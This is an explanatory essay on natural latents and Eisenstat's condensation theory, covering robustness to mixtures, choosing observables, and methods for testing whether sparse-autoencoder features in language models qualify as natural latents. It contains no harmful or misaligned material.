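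With strings of N bits and δ = 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, and the latents differ by N bits. If you hold the errors at a small value, N can double each time M rises by one. The difference between the latents can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

### How small is 50 bits?

Alice and Bob disagree about almost everything they could observe, even though fifty bits is tiny next to a million. Alice is certain to about fifteen decimal places that the strings will match, and Bob is equally certain that they won't. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* concedes that the two distributions are intuitively very different, and that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. Wentworth was reluctant to abandon KL divergence because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics.

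Several readers doubted that the example was a problem. One argued that concepts should sometimes change after a small update, since a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists model the brain. Another compared such changes to phase transitions, though he would be happier if they were rare. A third was replying to a reader who had pointed out that agreeing on what the observables are doesn't determine the latent, even when the KL divergence is small. He doubted that networks trained on slightly different data, or a language model and a person, would differ in the way Alice and Bob do.

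A different measure of closeness gives a better result. Suppose Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any event differ by at most t, and that Alice can read her latent from either observable with certainty. Under Bob's distribution, the two readings then disagree with probability at most t. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the redundancy error of her latent under Bob's distribution is at most

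h(t) + t · log₂(K − 1)

where K is the number of values her latent can take. If t is 1%, this is 0.12 bits for a four-bit latent and about 10,000 bits for a million-bit latent. Either way, Bob's latents must still contain most of hers. The channel example escapes this bound because t is nearly 1.

A KL divergence far below one bit forces t to be small. At 0.001 bits, t is at most 1.9%. But divergences add up over long observations. Two language models that differ by 0.01 bits per word differ by 50 bits over 5,000 words, so a divergence as large as 50 bits isn't enough reason to dismiss the example.

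### Keeping both hypotheses

One reader asked whether a realistic agent would use a single latent for the whole mixture. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep the concepts of both and try to find out which hypothesis is right. A latent can do the same for the channel if it equals the common string when the two strings match and the word "broken" when they don't. Its errors are below a trillionth of a bit under both distributions, so Alice and Bob could share it. However, the two conditions don't require them to, because Bob expects the value to be "broken" nearly every time and can replace the latent with a constant with almost no increase in error.

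One repair Wentworth suggests is to require latents that survive such updates. His candidate is the resampling construction, which redraws each observable from its distribution given the others. Alice's version of this latent still usually reveals a million bits more than Bob's. But for any particular value of the latent, they agree on what it implies about the strings to within about 100 bits on average.

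In July 2024, Wentworth added a proof that this kind of mismatch is at most n + 1 times the KL divergence between the two agents' distributions, where n is the number of observables. The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence and holds for any pair of distributions. For the channel, the limit is 150 bits. He called the bound mediocre because it grows with n. He also suggested rebuilding the theory around a single true distribution of the environment, which both agents would try to approximate.

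### Latents that survive mixing

Two months later, Wentworth took up mixtures from the other direction in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), which starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Suppose P₁, …, Pₖ are distributions over the same observables, and P is their average with weights α₁, …, αₖ. A latent is a fixed rule for producing a value from the observables, so you can apply the same rule under each distribution. The theorem is meant to show that if a latent is natural under the mixture, and stays natural when the weights change, it is natural under every component.

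For redundancy, the argument doesn't need the weights to change. The stochastic redundancy error under the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors under the components. No error is negative, so if the mixture's error is ε, the error under component j is at most ε/αⱼ. This bound is weak for components with tiny weights. In Alice's mixture, X₁ has an error of about a billionth of a bit and the broken channel has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound for the broken channel is about a million bits, which is also the actual error.

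Mediation is harder, because mixing can hide a dependence between the observables. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip. Under one component X₂ is a copy of X₁, and under the other it is the opposite. In an equal mixture X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Under either component alone, they have one bit of mutual information, so the constant does not mediate between them.

The post gives two definitions of robustness that are meant to exclude such cases. The first requires the errors to stay below ε for all possible weights. The theorem then follows immediately, because you can put all the weight on one component. The second requires the slope of the error with respect to the weights to be locally zero.

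The second version is false if the slope only has to be zero at the current weights, which is all the proof uses. The coin flips are a counterexample. When the copy has weight α, the constant's mediation error is 1 − h(α). Both the error and its slope are zero at α = ½, but the error rises to one bit at α = 0 and α = 1. The proof fails because it treats an average under one component as an average under another.

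The first version still gives a useful test. For the channel, the latent that can take the value "broken" has errors of at most one bit whatever the weights, compared with a million bits of shared information when the channel works. A reader suggested using the same test to find redness. In a data set of red cars and red apples that is 99% cars, the best latent would mostly describe cars. If the latent must work for every proportion of cars to apples, it should exclude anything specific to cars or apples and keep only the colour.

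### Three boxes of doughnuts

The theory also needs someone to divide the world into observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these as separate in space or time. One reader asked what happens when the parts share only some of their properties. In the reader's example, three boxes of doughnuts arrive at an office every day, and the reader takes one doughnut from each. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether the flavour ratio shared by the first two boxes prevents the size ratio from being a natural latent.

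Suppose each observable is everything you can see in one box, each box holds 1,000 doughnuts, and both ratios are unknown, like the bias of a coin. The first two boxes share at least 3.88 bits of information about flavour that the third doesn't contain. The mediation and strong redundancy errors of any latent over all three boxes must therefore add up to at least 3.88 bits, for the same reason as with the purple line that only two of three people shared.

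Another reader proposed splitting each observable into a size and a flavour. The size ratio is then approximately a natural latent over the three sets of sizes. But he saw that this makes abstractions too easy to find. Almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so with enough freedom to split things up, you could find a shared latent for car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpaper and philosophy papers, where a good method should find none.

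A third reply was that space and time supply the division. An agent's sensors and actuators are in particular places, and causes act locally, so the world already comes in small chunks of space and time. The agent can still choose how large to make the chunks, but the reader expected locality to determine most of the division.

This would rule out arbitrary groupings of distant objects, but it doesn't solve the doughnut problem. A doughnut's size and flavour are in the same place at the same time. Locality therefore makes whole doughnuts the observables, and no good natural latent exists for them.

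### What people have in common

Many everyday concepts apply to groups that contain smaller groups. Two siblings or two speakers of the same language resemble each other more than two strangers do. So if the observables are individual people, conditioning on a concept such as "human" can't make them independent.

Suppose 1,000 people live in 100 villages of ten, and each village has one custom, decided by a coin toss. Someone who knows everything that humans have in common can still learn about one villager's custom by watching a neighbour. An exact mediator must therefore contain all 100 customs as well as whatever is common to all humans. But one person reveals only their own village's custom, so the mediator falls at least 99 bits short of strong redundancy.

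Weak redundancy is easier to satisfy, because any 999 people reveal all the customs. The resulting natural latent is much larger than the concept "human", since it includes every custom. Dividing the people at random into two groups of 500 has a similar effect, because nearly every village will have someone in both groups, so the groups will share almost all the customs. If you choose one person from each village instead, the customs are independent, and what humans have in common is enough to satisfy the mediation condition.

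The same issue came up in the discussion of *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*. A reader imagined two models of the stock market, one that explains prices by the average rise across the market and one by a separate average for each sector. You could estimate either latent from half the stocks, provided each half contains plenty from every sector. He asked whether any weighted sum of natural latents must also be a natural latent. It need not be, because the market average is a weighted sum of the sector averages, but under the second model two bank stocks are still correlated when you know only the market average.

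The village example is a problem for the claim that ordinary concepts are natural latents. It is less of a problem for the translation guarantee, which requires only that Alice's concept be a redund and that Bob's latents mediate. If any one person reveals what all humans have in common, a mediator that contains 100 customs must also contain what all humans have in common.

### Which natural latents will an agent learn?

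A set of observables has at most one natural latent, up to small errors, but an agent can choose among a huge number of sets. One reader considered a collection of dogs. All of them share the features of dogs in general, and the dogs in any subset may share something more, such as having grey fur and three legs. A collection of only 30 dogs has over a billion subsets, too many for any agent to learn a latent for each. The theory doesn't specify which latents an agent will learn.

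One of the theory's developers suggested that latents spread over more of space and time are more likely to matter. The features common to all cats are spread over every cat on Earth, while one cat's genome is found only in its own cells. An agent that often meets a particular cat would have a reason to make an exception. The reader who had raised the issue replied that a mouse has to avoid the cat every time, and that what cats have in common around the world may not be what matters most about them. He thought agents end up with a "fractal of latents", most of which are irrelevant to communication or alignment.

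The suggestion about size is a plausible rule of thumb, but no theorem supports it. To predict what an agent will learn, you would also need to know its goals, its memory and what it has seen, and the two conditions refer to none of these.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, uses many latents at once. Each latent has a *scope*, which is the set of observables it helps to explain. For the doughnuts, the size ratio has all three boxes as its scope, and the flavour ratio has the first two. The third box's flavour ratio has only that box as its scope, and the remaining details of each box have only their own box. The theory does not require separating size from flavour in advance.

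Any such system must let you reconstruct each observable from the latents whose scope includes it. Eisenstat then scores the system by how much you have to read to answer a question about some of the observables, which requires reading every latent whose scope includes at least one of those observables.

*Elementary Condensation* works through a small example in which a coin toss chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic contains one bit, and each word adds one more. The table compares how many bits you have to read under three ways of organising this information.

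| Question about | Least possible | Each word stored separately | Topic covers all three words | Topic covers only words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If you store the words separately, you read the topic again with every word. If the topic covers only words 2 and 3, you have to store it a second time with word 1. Of the three systems, only the one whose topic covers all the words is optimal for every question.

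In general, let Y_A be the latent with scope A. The *conditioned score* for a question about a set of observables B is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose scope strictly contains A)

where the sum runs over every scope A that overlaps B. The conditional entropies allow you to use broad latents when decoding narrower ones. The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in question. A *perfect condensation* reaches this limit for every B.

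Some distributions have no perfect condensation, even approximately. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let X₃ record whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. With no shared latent available, a perfect condensation would have to store three separate bits, although the three observables contain only two bits in total. This distribution has no natural latent either. Given X₁, the other two observables share one bit, so the errors of any latent total at least one bit.

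### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat's main result is that two perfect condensations of the same observables must largely agree. If Y and Z are the two condensations, then for every scope A, Y_A is a function of the latents in Z whose scope is A or contains A. The same is true with Y and Z exchanged.

With three observables, this follows from the theorem that any mediator determines any redund. In a perfect condensation, any single observable in a latent's scope determines that latent. The scope of Y₁₂ is the first two observables and the scope of Y₁₂₃ is all three, so both latents are redunds over X₁ and X₂. In the other system, Z₁₂ and Z₁₂₃ together contain everything that connects X₁ to X₂, so together they mediate between X₁ and X₂. By the theorem, they determine Y₁₂ and Y₁₂₃.

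A second step shows that Z₁₂₃ alone determines Y₁₂₃. By the same reasoning, the pair Z₁₃ and Z₁₂₃ also determines Y₁₂₃. Since Z₁₂ and Z₁₃ are independent given Z₁₂₃, the theorem applies again, with Z₁₂₃ as the mediator. Larger systems need more steps of this kind.

The agreement is cumulative, so individual latents need not match. For the first word in the example, one system might store "cat", while another stores only "first option on the list". You can't work out the word from the second entry unless you also know the topic, but once you include the topic, the two systems contain the same information.

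For imperfect scores, Eisenstat has a more general theorem that bounds the remaining uncertainty in bits. Some information may have moved into latents with nearby scopes, so you may need a few more of them to recover a given latent. The errors also depend on how far the latents depart from the independence pattern of a perfect condensation.

### Where the two theories coincide

With two observables, a latent shared by both can be part of a good condensation only if it is nearly a deterministic natural latent. Let Λ be the shared latent, and store each observable separately with its own scope. The amounts by which the scores exceed their lower limits are

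for X₁ alone: H(Λ | X₁)

for X₂ alone: H(Λ | X₂)

for both: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ | X₁, X₂)

The first two are the redundancy errors. The third is the mediation error plus whatever uncertainty about Λ remains after you have seen both observables.

The same construction works for any number of observables. If a natural latent has mediation and strong deterministic redundancy errors of at most ε, you can give it all the observables as its scope and store each observable separately. No score then exceeds its lower limit by more than 2ε. The uniqueness of exact natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. No scope is larger than the full set, so each of two such latents must be a function of the other alone.

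In the other direction, a condensation contains many natural latents. For any group of observables, the latents that help explain at least two of them together form a weak natural latent. For the three boxes, this includes the size ratio and the shared flavour ratio, because any two boxes are enough to estimate both. A strong natural latent requires nearly all the information shared within the group to be in latents that cover the whole group. The first two boxes meet this condition, but the full set doesn't because the flavour ratio does not cover all three.

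Condensation is therefore more general, although its guarantee for any single latent is weaker. It also handles the villages better, because a latent for what humans have in common can cover all 1,000 people, while a latent for each custom covers one village. The number of possible scopes doubles with each added observable, so searching all of them quickly becomes impractical.

*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* examines a looser version of the theory, in which recovering a latent may require more than a set number of the observables in its scope. That suits concepts like "dog", which you can't recognise from a single atom. The post proves that low conditioned scores imply the looser version's recovery and independence conditions, but the converse requires a stronger recovery condition.

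Both theories still depend on the choice of observables. *Condensation and Relevance* describes condensation as starting, like natural latents, from a few variables on which two agents already agree. The post also discusses a version of condensation that uses written strings in place of probabilities. For flips of a biased coin, this version can use the bias only if each observable groups several flips, because recording a single flip takes at least one binary digit however predictable it is.

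The million-bit channel is also a problem for condensation. Alice's and Bob's latents each give a condensation within about two billionths of a bit of perfect, but Alice's contains a million shared bits and Bob's contains none. Eisenstat's theorem, like Wentworth and Lorell's, requires the two agents to start from the same distribution.

*Elementary Condensation* also describes a first trial on language models, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its author turned features from the models' activations into yes-or-no latents and based each latent's scope on the words it correlated with. On openings of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder scored better than those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Both scored better than random directions. When the shared latent was a choice among 50 words, principal component analysis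 scored better than the autoencoder, because each autoencoder feature tended to stand for a single word. The author hasn't yet tested whether two sets of features that both score well contain the same concepts, as Eisenstat's theorem would predict.

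## What it would take for a feature to qualify

Whether a feature is a natural latent depends on which observables you choose. *Natural Latents The Concepts*, an informal companion to the mathematics, gives the example of two gas-filled cylinders whose pistons push against each other. Once they settle, the two gases have the same pressure but may have different temperatures. If the observables are distant chunks of the first gas, its pressure and temperature together form a natural latent. If the observables are the two cylinders, only the pressure is a natural latent, because you can't work out the first gas's temperature from the second gas.

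Whether a feature qualifies also depends on the range of situations you consider. The same post describes a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent, and the natural latent is a constant. When it is strong, most of the grid points the same way, and that shared direction is the natural latent. Similarly, the language of a text might qualify over a multilingual collection, but if every text is in English, it is just a constant.

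### Choosing the parts

The simplest choice is to cut one input into pieces, such as patches of an image or passages of a text. The colour of a bicycle and the subject of a conversation are good candidates because they show up in many of the pieces. In a video of someone moving a chair, the chair's shape could qualify when the pieces are separate frames, and its position could qualify when they are parts of the chair within one frame. If a feature qualifies, any model whose latents account for the connection between the pieces must contain it.

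Single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads, usually make poor pieces. Few of them reveal the subject of a text, and neighbouring tokens share grammar that the subject doesn't explain. Using longer passages with a gap between them reduces both problems. *Priors in Time* (2025) criticises sparse autoencoders for assuming independence over time when many attributes of a text persist. Its alternative splits each token's activations into a predictable component and a component perpendicular to it. The predictable component is the more promising place to look for natural latents over passages.

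If the observables are several instances of a kind, such as large groups of dogs, the candidate latent is what dogs have in common. Whether a particular picture shows a dog is a different latent, defined over the parts of that picture. It changes from picture to picture, so a network could represent it as an activation. The general properties of dogs don't change, so a trained network would hold them mostly in its weights, where a search for directions in activation space would miss them. An exception is a language model that reads many examples in one prompt and estimates their common properties in its activations.

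A positive result over instances would mean learners that were given examples of different dogs could still arrive at the same summary. Which summary qualifies depends on the data. A reader pointed out that for earthquakes or personal wealth, where a few huge values dominate, the average of a realistic sample is unreliable. The rate at which larger values become rarer is a better candidate.

Earlier and later text are the most convenient observables for a language model. A feature that the model computes from the first half of a text has no redundancy error given that half, so to test redundancy you only have to measure how well the second half reveals the feature. The language of the text would probably pass this test. A record of the tenth word would fail unless later text revealed that word. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case in which a process runs long enough to scramble everything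 about its starting state except one conserved component, which is then approximately a natural latent between the early and late states.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* works out what an interpretability researcher could conclude about a network that predicts rolls of a biased die. If activations along certain directions mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, they encode the bias, perhaps with other information. If you can estimate those activations from either set of rolls alone, they encode nothing beyond the bias, and perhaps only part of it, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. If both conditions hold, the activations carry the same information as the bias.

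A network's whole memory satisfies mediation more easily than a few directions do. When a language model writes a text, everything it carries forward from the first half mediates exactly between the halves, like Bob's running memory. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, this includes the activations at every earlier position, because the computation for later tokens can use all of them. For text that people wrote, the memory's mediation error is at most the number of bits by which the model's predictions of the second half fall short of the best possible ones. Even a tiny shortfall per word adds up over a long text, and once the total reaches one bit, the bound guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no feature. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but someone would have to show that.

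A fourth option is to show the same image to several networks and treat their activations as the observables. If each network's activations preserve enough detail to reconstruct the image, then the image itself is an exact natural latent, because it also determines all the activations. A positive result might therefore show only that the networks received the same image.

Agreement between networks is interesting when they could have kept or arranged the information differently. Even then, it may not show that every capable system would agree. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) question whether similarities between artificial networks and brains imply universal representations of reality. Differences between systems can also mislead. In an example from *Abstractions are not Natural*, two systems explore the same world, one with a colour camera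 and the other with a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, this is hardly evidence against natural abstractions, because the second never received the necessary observations.

### A bit that each half shows imperfectly

Suppose a feature F is a yes-or-no bit, and each half of an input gives a reading of it that is wrong with probability q. The two readings err independently, so F mediates between them exactly. Its redundancy error is h(q) for each half, where h(q) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, if F is equally likely to be yes or no. The readings disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so a constant leaves

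1 − h(2q(1 − q))

bits unexplained. With q at 10%, this is Alice's bag of two coins again.

The table also includes a feature that is present in only 1% of inputs. All errors are in bits.

| Inputs with the feature | Error rate q | Redundancy error per half | Total error of the feature | Total error of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.469 | 0.938 | 0.320 |
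| 1% | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.003 |

The common feature is a far better latent than a constant when q is 1%, but a worse one when q is 10%. The two totals are equal when q is about 4.8%.

A feature that fails to qualify with small parts can qualify with larger ones. Suppose each part contains three patches, and each patch shows the common feature with an independent 10% chance of error. The redundancy error per part falls from 0.469 bits to 0.138, while the information that the parts share rises from 0.32 bits to 0.75. The feature's total error is then 0.28 bits, well below the constant's 0.75. The improvement would be smaller if the patches' errors were correlated.

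Rare features need much more accurate readings. With a 1% error rate, a feature present in 1% of inputs produces as many false alarms as correct detections, so a positive reading is right only half the time. Its total error is slightly higher than a constant's, even though every error in that row is below 0.05 bits. A researcher who accepted anything under 0.1 bits would accept both the feature and the constant.

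No fixed number of bits can therefore serve as the threshold for all features. The most a constant can leave unexplained in a feature's readings is the feature's own entropy, and that entropy is only 0.08 bits for a feature present in 1% of inputs. But according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a substantial fraction of the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which corresponds to entropies of 0.47 to 1 bit.

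### Running the test on real activations

The halves of a real input have to reach the network separately. If a language model reads the whole text, it can copy information from the first half into its activations for the second. You would then find the feature in both sets of activations even if the second half's words revealed nothing about it. You can avoid this by running the model on each half alone, or by using the raw words as the observables and measuring how well each half predicts the feature's value on the whole text.

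The next step is to round the feature, since a continuous activation will usually have an infinite deterministic error. The simplest rounding has two levels, active and inactive, but a few more levels may preserve more of what the halves share. The threshold affects both errors, so it is worth trying several and checking the best one on new data.

You can estimate the redundancy error by training a second model to predict the rounded feature from one half, X₁. Its log loss in bits is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the true value. On new inputs, this loss can't be lower than H(F | X₁), apart from sampling error. A low loss is therefore good evidence of redundancy, while a high loss is weaker evidence against it because a better predictor might exist.

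Mediation is harder to confirm, since you would have to show that nothing in one half helps predict anything in the other once you know the feature. It is easy to refute, because you only need to find one property of each half, such as the author's spelling of "colour", and show that the two are still correlated when the feature is fixed. Their mutual information conditional on the feature is a lower bound on the mediation error. However, sampling can create false correlations. If two independent variables each have 100 equally likely values, estimating their mutual information from the counts in 100,000 samples will give about 0.07 bits, although the true value is zero. That is as large as some of the errors in the table, so you would need to correct for it.

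You should then run the same calculation for a constant, to check whether the feature explains anything, and for a network with random weights, to check whether learning contributed to the result. The second check is needed because two patches of a red bicycle will produce related activations in almost any network.

A test may fail because of a flaw in the dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that when features form a hierarchy, a sparse autoencoder can learn entries that stay inactive in seemingly arbitrary cases, even if the underlying features are linear and sparse. For example, an entry for trees might be inactive on passages about firs because another entry covers firs. An autoencoder that allows too few active entries can also mix correlated features together.

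*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports another case, in which two entries had similar effects on the network but responded to different determiners (words such as "the" and "this"). One was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but both were active in only seven cases. If one half of a text contained the first kind of determiner and the other half contained the second, neither entry would look redundant. A combined feature that is active whenever either entry is active might pass, so it makes sense to test such groups as well as individual entries.

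### Which guarantee you keep

Few features will meet the strictest definition, so it matters what you can still conclude from the weaker ones. In the table, a "good mediator" is any set of latents that makes the parts independent, or nearly independent, once you know the latents' values.

| What you have shown | What a good mediator must contain | What you lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact natural latent | The feature, with no uncertainty | Nothing, though realistic data seldom have one |
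| Approximate deterministic natural latent | The feature, to within the sum of the errors | Certainty, especially in rare cases |
| Approximate stochastic natural latent | Nearly everything the feature reveals about the parts | The feature's own value |
| Mediation and weak redundancy | The feature, to within an error that adds up over the parts | Often the whole guarantee, if there are many parts |
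| Redundancy alone | The feature, to within the sum of the errors | Uniqueness, and any assurance that the feature explains what the parts share |

For the common feature with 1% errors, any exact mediator leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about F, so someone who knew the mediator could guess F with an error rate of at most 8%. With 10% errors there is almost no guarantee, as with single flips of Alice's coins.

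The stochastic version is useful when you don't know what F is. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two. Three readings of the common feature with 1% errors nearly meet this condition. Any two share 0.86 bits, which falls to 0.04 bits once you know the third. The three stochastic errors add up to 0.12 bits, so the machine-checked theorem with a factor of 7 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.85 bits, just under the 0.86 bits for a constant. Using one reading as the latent for the other two gives a total error of only 0.32 bits.

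Redundancy alone is the most realistic target for a single feature. Suppose two halves of a text share ten independent facts, such as its language and whether it is a recipe, and each is a fair bit that can be determined from either half alone. All ten together are an exact natural latent. Any one of them has no redundancy error, but it leaves nine bits of the shared information unexplained, while a constant leaves all ten. A single fact therefore fails mediation badly, but every exact mediator determines it.

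If the network's latents together mediate, a human concept only has to be redundant, as with Alice and Bob. But a constant is perfectly redundant, so the concept must also contain more information than the bound leaves uncertain.

You can restore mediation for one feature by treating the other facts as known background. *Natural Latents The Concepts* allows this, with the example of a chair whose position is a natural latent over its parts once you know its temperature and how it is vibrating. The theorem works as before if you add the background B to every condition:

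H(F | M, B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M, B) + H(F | X₁, B) + H(F | X₂, B)

Here M is Bob's latent. He can now recover the feature only if he also knows B. The test can also become too easy. If the background already determines the feature, the right side can be small even when the feature can't be recovered from either half alone.

### Features that no part reveals

A feature that depends on a combination of parts can fail redundancy completely. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let F record whether they match. Knowing either bit alone leaves one full bit of uncertainty about F, the maximum for a binary feature. F also fails mediation, because once you know whether the bits match, each determines the other. A constant would satisfy both conditions exactly, since the bits are independent. Yet a language model might need a feature like F to detect that an answer contradicts the question.

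A reader raised the same objection with an imaginary machine built atom by atom. One of its arms might be in the same position whether the machine was gathering resources or travelling fast, so you couldn't tell from any small piece what the machine was doing. The reader suggested building abstractions in levels, with molecules as latents over atoms and larger structures as latents over molecules, but admitted that this didn't quite work yet.

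A feature that fails redundancy over one choice of parts can sometimes satisfy it over another. For example, you can't tell whether a poem rhymes from one line, but you may be able to tell from any one stanza, so rhyme can satisfy redundancy if the parts are stanzas instead of lines. This only works for combinations that recur. A single contradiction between the first and last pages of a report would still fail.

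### Why the conditions can't pick out a direction

Suppose the natural latent over some parts of an input consists of three independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. You can relabel their eight possible combinations in any one-to-one way and read the new labels as three yes-or-no features. Ignoring the order of the features and swaps of yes and no, there are 840 such sets. Every set contains the same information and consists of three independent features. Like Bob's encryption of the green lines, relabelling leaves every entropy unchanged, so all 840 sets are equally natural.

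The gas has the same ambiguity. Its temperature, pressure and density obey the ideal gas law, so any two determine the third. You can therefore describe the natural latent using any two of them, and every pair satisfies the conditions equally well.

This matters for anyone who hopes to find a particular human concept inside a network. A reader observed that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". A network that contains both could encode any combination of the two, and you would still have to separate them.

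The problem also affects sparse autoencoders. An image generator might draw animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. Given pictures of far more than fifty species, an autoencoder might find one dictionary entry for each species, because only one needs to be active at a time. If each species has its own combination of values, the list of species and the fifty variables contain the same information about which animal to draw. The species list might be sparser, but the network could do all its calculations with variables like size and furriness. You can't use naturality to determine which description matches those calculations.

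The shape of a representation also doesn't affect whether it qualifies. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a research page from an interpretability company, describes geometric structure in how language models represent numbers, days and months. A network could arrange the months in a circle or give each its own direction, and the two arrangements are equally natural if you can recover the month exactly from both. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research account, Wentworth concedes that natural latents say a lot about what information to pass around and much less about how to represent it.

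Additional observables can sometimes settle the choice. Pressure and temperature describe the first cylinder as well as density and temperature do, but only the pressure is shared with the second cylinder, which singles it out. *The Plan* describes a similar way to break a large summary into components, by looking for those that are natural over different chunks of a system. In a text, the subject might stay the same across chapters while the speaker changes. This would separate the subject from a combined "subject and speaker" feature, but giving the subject a direction in activation space would still require a further assumption, such as linearity or sparsity, and evidence that the network uses the direction.

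### If networks aren't made of separate features

Some researchers doubt that there is a definite list of features to test. The *strong feature hypothesis* says that a network represents everything it uses as directions in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network. Considerable evidence supports the weaker claim that many directions represent recognisable things, but that claim doesn't imply the strong hypothesis.

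A critic who works on sparse autoencoders has argued that even simple concepts may not break down into features in one obvious way. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and it isn't clear which is more basic. A dictionary can also keep growing without becoming more informative. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six entries are enough to describe them, but a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each coloured shape. At the extreme, it could have an entry for every example in the data.

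Other variables may have a clear function inside the network without describing anything in its input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, for instance, but you wouldn't understand the counter by looking at which inputs activate it. The counter would probably fail a test over two halves of a text, but it might pass a test over successive states of the computation, since each state reveals the current count.

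The critic's deeper objection is that a system can behave as if it knows something without representing it anywhere as a separate item. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. It must have a variable for the chosen move by the end, but the reasons for the choice may be spread across the whole search. Similarly, finding a direction for Arabic text doesn't show how the network recognises Arabic, for example by its alphabet or its grammar.

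The translation theorem doesn't depend on the strong feature hypothesis, because it applies to all of a network's latents together, however hard the information is to extract. Every direction in a network could therefore fail when tested alone, even if the network's activations together determine every redund in its data.

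## Learning theory and experiments on synthetic data

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons for expecting networks to learn natural latents, and both rest on assumptions about training. One is that limited bandwidth favours the smallest mediator, and the other is that unreliable inputs favour the largest redund.

The bandwidth argument assumes that carrying useless information puts a network at a disadvantage. In the simplest version of the two drawings, each picture contains one bit for its green line and one for its purple line, and only the green line helps predict the other picture. If a network can pass on only one bit about the first picture, it has to pass on the green line to predict the second. If it has room for two bits, it can pass on the whole picture and predict just as well. The network may also need the purple line for another task. If the channel is too narrow for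 the natural latent, the network has to drop part of it, and what it keeps depends on which mistakes training penalises most.

Even an ideal bottleneck guarantees only mediation. The smallest summary of X₁ that predicts X₂ as well as possible merges all the values of X₁ that lead to the same prediction. If an exact natural latent exists, it is this summary. Otherwise the summary may include details that X₂ doesn't reveal. For two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the summary is the number of heads in the first batch, and most of the information in that count can't be recovered from the second batch. A narrower channel could help by forcing the network to round the count.

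The robustness argument assumes that inputs go missing during training. If they never do, a network gains nothing from being able to work without them. The argument also assumes that the network's task depends on everything the inputs share. A network that only has to detect bicycles can ignore their colour, although colour is a redund over patches of the picture. Some tasks even require features that cannot be inferred from any single input.

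### What two views have in common

Contrastive learning comes close to testing the robustness argument. A network receives two altered versions, or *views*, of the same image, such as two crops. It learns to produce similar outputs for views of the same image and different outputs for different images. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, the network learns exactly what the views have in common.

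In their model, some process f produces an image from two groups of hidden variables, the content c and the style s. The other view has the same content but a changed style:

x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

The network g then minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalises different outputs for the two views. The entropy term rewards outputs that are spread out, so the network can't just give the same output for every image. By the theorem, any smooth g that minimises this objective is an invertible function of the content, so its output contains all of the content and none of the style.

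To prove this, they first construct a function of the content alone that is best on both terms. Its outputs always agree, and they are spread evenly over the available range, which gives the highest possible entropy. Any other minimiser must match it on both terms. A minimiser's output therefore can't depend on style, because some changes of style would then make the two outputs disagree. Finally, they show that a smooth function of the content with evenly spread outputs must be invertible.

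The theorem allows content to influence style, but it has several demanding assumptions:

- The process f is smooth and invertible, so each view preserves all the hidden variables.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of values is possible.
- Every style variable changes in some pairs and can move freely within some range.
- The network has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables.
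- Training uses unlimited data and finds the best possible solution.

Because f is invertible, you can compute the content from either view, so it is an exact redund. The proof also shows that any smooth function that always takes the same value on both views depends only on the content. The content is therefore the largest redund of this kind.

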